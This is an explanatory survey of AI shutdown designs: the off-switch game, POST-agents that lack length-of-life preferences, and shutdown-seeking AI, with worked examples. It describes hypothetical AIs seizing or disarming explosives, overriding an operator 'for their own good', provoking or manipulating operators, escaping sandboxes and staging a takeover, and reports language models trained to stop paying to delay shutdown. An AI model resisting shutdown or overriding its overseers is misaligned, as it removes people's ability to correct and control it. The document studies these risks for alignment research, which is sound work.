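Utility indifference leaves the AI's goals as they were and changes only the value it assigns to an explosion. Other designs give the AI a different reason to accept destruction. It could be unsure what people want and treat the operator's decision as evidence, it could have no preference between a short life and a long one, or it could want people to shut it down. For each design, we need to ask whether the AI would seize the explosives or provoke the operator into using them, whether a threat would still deter it, and how much useful work people would lose.

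### An AI that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can bypass its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

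*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −40 to 60 to her, while doing nothing is worth 0. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel and says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and nothing happens, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

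Asking is worth 8 more than booking because Alice prevents the bad bookings. There is a 40% chance that the booking is bad, and a bad one would leave her 20 worse off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by asking first, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The robot's reason for leaving the switch alone depends on the human's judgement. If the human pressed it at random, the robot could always do at least as well by acting or switching itself off as by waiting. An indifferent AI instead plans as if the explosives will fail, and doesn't treat the operator's decision to press as evidence about its plan.

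In Armstrong's scenario, an AI of this kind would leave the explosives alone, because if the operator pressed the button, that would be evidence that the AI's plan was probably bad for people. An explosion does more damage than an off switch, but a careful operator would allow for that and press the button only if the plan were worse. The AI wouldn't provoke an explosion either, since doing harm to alarm the operator would work against its own goal. It would treat a threat mainly as information about what people want. If people threaten to blow it up for taking over the steelworks, they presumably don't want it to have them.

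All this assumes that the makers have already given the AI the goal of doing what people want, and that only the details are missing. The makers in Armstrong's scenario don't know whether they have succeeded in giving it that goal.

### When the AI trusts itself more than the operator

An AI that is certain what people want gains nothing by asking its operator, and has a reason not to ask if the operator might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

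Neth shows that even a small chance of error can make it better for the robot not to ask. Suppose the robot now thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But Alice may lie or deceive herself, or the robot may mishear her. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2%. The less confident robot in the first example would still ask unless ε was above about 31%.

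With the same numbers, an AI that was 90% sure that taking over the steelworks would benefit people would seize the explosives if it expected the operator to be wrong more than about once in 80 decisions. It would believe it was doing this for the operator's own good.

Neth's main complaint is that the design was meant to spare people from writing down exactly what they value, but they now have to give the AI suitable initial beliefs about what they value, which may be just as hard. Letting the AI hear the operator's view and then decide for itself doesn't help. With a 2% error rate, the confident robot would book the hotel whatever Alice said.

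Neth also doubts that every AI would want to learn what people think. An AI whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it could be misleading. An AI may also refuse if it isn't sure it will draw the right conclusions from what it hears. A realistic AI should have some doubt about this, because perfect reasoning often takes an impractical amount of computation.

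In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved that when the human has limited powers of reasoning, the AI stays under supervision only if it takes its own uncertainty into account. They also found that training could make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better. Someone who can't compare the two but has to choose may choose differently the next time, and the AI may take this for irrationality.

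Benavoli and colleagues would design the AI so that no amount of useful work could outweigh an instruction to shut down. This would help with an overconfident AI. But the AI would have to learn that the value of shutting down depends on what the human has just told it to do, which they acknowledge is hard to learn from people's choices.

Asking for approval makes the AI less useful mainly because it has to wait while an operator understands each plan well enough to judge it. If waiting loses too much value, the AI may act without asking. For the confident robot, asking is worth only 0.5 more than booking, so a delay that reduced the value to Alice by 1 would make it book without asking, even if she never made a mistake.

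### An AI with no preference about how long it lives

Thornley's theorems on shutdown resistance assume that an AI can compare any two prospects. He proposes building an AI that can't compare some prospects, which he calls a POST-agent, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is one possible life of the AI, which ends when it shuts down. A POST-agent that makes paper clips prefers the life with more clips if both lives are the same length. It has no preference between lives of different lengths, which here means that it chooses between them at random.

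A POST-agent's lack of preference between a short life and a long one differs from valuing them equally. If an AI values a short life with 100 clips exactly as much as a long life with 100, one more clip in the long life gives it a reason to disarm the explosives. Armstrong's correction makes the two lives equal in value again by making the explosion worth one more clip too, so it has to be recalculated for every history. A POST-agent needs no correction, because it would still choose at random if the long life had 1,000 clips.

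A real AI would rarely know how long each plan would let it live. Its life could end early whether or not it disarms the explosives. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, a POST-agent gives up nothing to change these chances. In the strongest version of the result, the agent adds up what a plan is worth at each possible length of life and ignores how likely each length is. The table gives an example.

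| Plan | Clips in a short life | Clips in a long life | Chance of a short life | Average number of clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the explosives alone | 100 | 300 | 90% | 120 |
| Disarm them first | 90 | 290 | 10% | 270 |

An ordinary AI disarms the explosives because it expects 270 clips if it does and 120 if it doesn't. A POST-agent leaves them alone because its total is 100 + 300 = 400 for leaving them and 90 + 290 = 380 for disarming them. For the same reason, it wouldn't give up clips to cause an explosion.

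But the prospect of a short life doesn't deter it from defecting. It defects openly if that would produce more clips in both a short life and a long one, however likely the operator is to blow it up. As with utility indifference, people have to rely on the operator to stop it.

Explosives are also a poor off switch for this AI, because they can destroy its work. Suppose it expects open defection to yield 4,000 clips in a long life and none in a short one, because the explosion would destroy its warehouse. If it disarmed the explosives first, it would make 10 fewer clips, but it would still have 90 in the warehouse if people then stopped it early by cutting the power. Disarming is worth 90 + 3,990 = 4,080 to it, and leaving the explosives alone is worth 4,000, so it disarms them. Armstrong's correction avoids this by compensating the AI for the lost clips. People would do better to stop a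 POST-agent by cutting the power, which leaves the warehouse standing.

### Training an AI to have no such preference

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained simple agents to behave this way. Each agent moved around a small grid collecting coins until it shut down, and could step on a button to delay the shutdown. It went through the same grid 32 times in a row without remembering earlier runs. Whenever it chose a length of life it had already chosen often, its coins earned less reward. For example, if it had chosen the long life in the first two runs, a coin in the third earned 0.9 times the usual reward in another long life and about 1.11 times in a short one. Because the agent couldn't remember its choices, it couldn't alternate between the two lengths, so its best strategy was to pick one at random and then collect as much as it could in that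 time.

On grids they had never seen, these agents collected about 74% of the coin value available in a life of the length they chose. Agents trained with an ordinary reward collected 67% or 64%, depending on the training method. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the new agents from memorising those grids.

The new agents scored about 0.75 on a measure of how randomly they chose between lengths, where 1 means choosing evenly between two lengths and 0 means always choosing the same one. The ordinary agents scored 0. A score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time, so the new agents had learned to vary their choice but still chose one length more often in many grids.

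The revised version of *Towards shutdownable agents* adds a test closer to the detonator scenario. Two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, were trained on written choices between lives of known length. They were then tested on 500 new problems in which they could give up points to make shutdown more likely to come later. This trade raised their average score but lowered their score for any given length of life, so a POST-agent should refuse it.

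Training roughly halved the average probability of paying. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's dropped to 0.23 from 0.42. The share of problems in which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% for Qwen and 53% for Llama to less than 1% for each. This is encouraging, because the training included no uncertain shutdowns. But a probability of 0.30 is still high for a safety measure. An AI that took each of ten independent opportunities with that probability would have a 97% chance of taking at least one. It would do much better if it always made its most likely choice.

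Llama also seems to have partly learned to avoid the shutdown option altogether, which the researchers did not intend. In a control test, influencing the shutdown would have improved its score in a life of any length, so a POST-agent should have done it, but Llama was still reluctant. It is unclear whether this habit makes a model safer, because nobody knows how it would carry over to a more capable model with other ways to influence its operator.

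Successors remain a problem. In the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, Thornley accepted that a POST-agent would build helpers if they were useful enough at every length of life. He added that exact copies would have no preference about shutdown either, and that people would probably notice the helpers because the AI wouldn't spend resources to hide them. This helps if people can send a shutdown order to every copy, but not if they only have an explosive charge under the original.

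### Does the design give up too much?

Thorstad objects that Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness in a way that hides how much less a POST-agent can achieve. Their measure is the share of the available coins an agent collects in a life of the length it has chosen, so an agent that chooses a short life with few coins can still get a perfect score. Thorstad describes a grid in which a life lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses the button and has time to collect both coins. A POST-agent chooses between the two lengths at random, so it presses the button only about half the time. If there were 100 coins to collect in the long life and one in the short life, the POST-agent would collect about 50 on average and the ordinary agent would collect 100.

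He compares the POST-agent to someone who argues that they shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off with the money. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A POST-agent likewise does its best for each possible length of its life without considering how its actions affect that length.

The grid exaggerates the problem in one respect. A POST-agent chooses at random when it knows how long it will run under each option. When it is uncertain, Thornley expects it to behave like an ordinary AI that is sure it can't affect when it shuts down. Such an AI could still run a steelworks well, and wouldn't decide at random whether to stay on.

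But it would neglect anything whose only benefit was to keep it running. It wouldn't spend a minute on maintenance to prevent a fatal breakdown, even if the breakdown would lose years of work. People could do the maintenance themselves, or make it part of the AI's job. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning, and plan to test how much such agents achieve without adjusting for how long they run. Until someone runs that test, Thorstad's objection still applies to tasks in which staying on is a large part of success.

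### An AI that wants people to destroy it

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is shutdown. That goal alone isn't enough to make an AI useful. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 design in which the agent received a negative reward in every situation except shutdown, where it received zero. The agent would shut down as soon as it could, which made it fairly safe but not very useful.

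Goldstein and Robinson would therefore block the AI's access to its shutdown button and grant access in return for work. They might lock the button in a safe that opens only if someone breaks a cryptographic code. An AI that can't break the code has to earn access. If it learns to hack, it can open the safe and will shut itself down, so the safe also protects against an AI that gains this dangerous ability.

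They argue that shutdown is easier to define than human welfare. It could mean, for instance, that the AI's use of computing power falls below a certain level. An AI that seeks shutdown also can't overdo its goal, because it stops acting once it succeeds. In contrast, an AI that wants a thousand paper clips might keep making more in case it had miscounted.

In the detonator scenario, this goal makes the explosion a reward. The AI might seize the detonator, but only to set off the explosives. It could also cause trouble to get the operator to set them off, because Armstrong's operator presses the button at the first sign of trouble.

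Suppose the AI values its destruction at 1 and anything else at 0. If the operator always notices a defection and the explosives work 99.9% of the time, defecting is worth 0.999. The AI would work honestly only if it was more than 99.9% sure people would destroy it afterwards as promised. A more alert operator or more reliable explosives would make defection more attractive. The weak AI from the earlier examples has only about an 8% chance of capturing the detonator, but it doesn't need to if it can frighten the person holding it into setting off the explosives.

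An operator who refuses to press the button leaves a misbehaving AI running and gives it a reason to do something worse. If the AI wants permanent destruction, the operator could pause it instead, which would stop it without rewarding it. But then the AI would have a reason to disable the pause switch, which is Armstrong's original problem.

Soares and colleagues warned that an AI that wants to be shut down would manipulate people into doing it, but Goldstein and Robinson think the danger is manageable. They consider an AI that fears it would get no second chance if it tried to shut itself down and failed, and so decides to disempower humanity first. They reply that people might stop the takeover, so trying to shut down directly would be more reliable. People who saw a takeover coming could also let the AI shut down. That would end the crisis, but an AI that expected this response would have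 a reason to start a takeover.

Goldstein and Robinson also warn that an AI with access to a bomb might kill a large part of the population when it destroyed itself. An AI that regarded all its copies as itself might even try to destroy the whole world to make sure none survived. Armstrong's explosives are a bad fit for an AI that wants to destroy itself, because its makers would be training it to want an explosion.

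*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary goal. The AI would run in a weak sandbox inside a strong one, with the shutdown button between them. If it gained a dangerous new ability, it could break out of the weak sandbox and reach the button before it could escape into the world.

Conitzer lists several ways this could go wrong. The AI might delay its shutdown and make major changes to the world first, so that its plan couldn't fail. It might waste time looking for the button, although Conitzer thinks its makers could get it to give up soon and work instead. Or it might work well for years, until people depended on it, and then find the button.

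Conitzer also sketches a proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous AI. The proof assumes that an AI needs less ability to reach the button than to be dangerous, that people test an AI between those two levels, that it presses the button immediately, and that people then stop building stronger ones. The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, because a company whose AI shuts itself down loses its product and could get it back by making the button a little harder to reach. Each time it did so, the AI could become more dangerous before it shut down.

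### The designs side by side

The table assumes that the makers succeed in giving the AI the intended goal. None of the three newer designs makes the threat of an explosion work better. Two of them remove most of the motive to seize the explosives, and the third makes the AI want to use them.

| Design | Does it seize the explosives? | Does it provoke an explosion? | Does the threat deter it? | What do people lose? |
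|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threat | Yes, if q1 is above b | No | Only if b is between q1 and q0 | Little, while it cooperates |
| Utility indifference | Only if it gains something else by it | Only if it gains something else by it | No | Preparation for a sudden stop |
| Unsure what people want | Only if it trusts itself more than the operator | No | Only as a sign of what people want | Time spent waiting for approval |
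| No preference about length of life | Only if it gains something else by it or protects its work | Only if it gains something else by it | Only through the loss of its work | Work that depends on its staying on |
| Wants to be shut down | Yes, to set them off | Yes | No, the explosion is a reward | All further work once it reaches the button |
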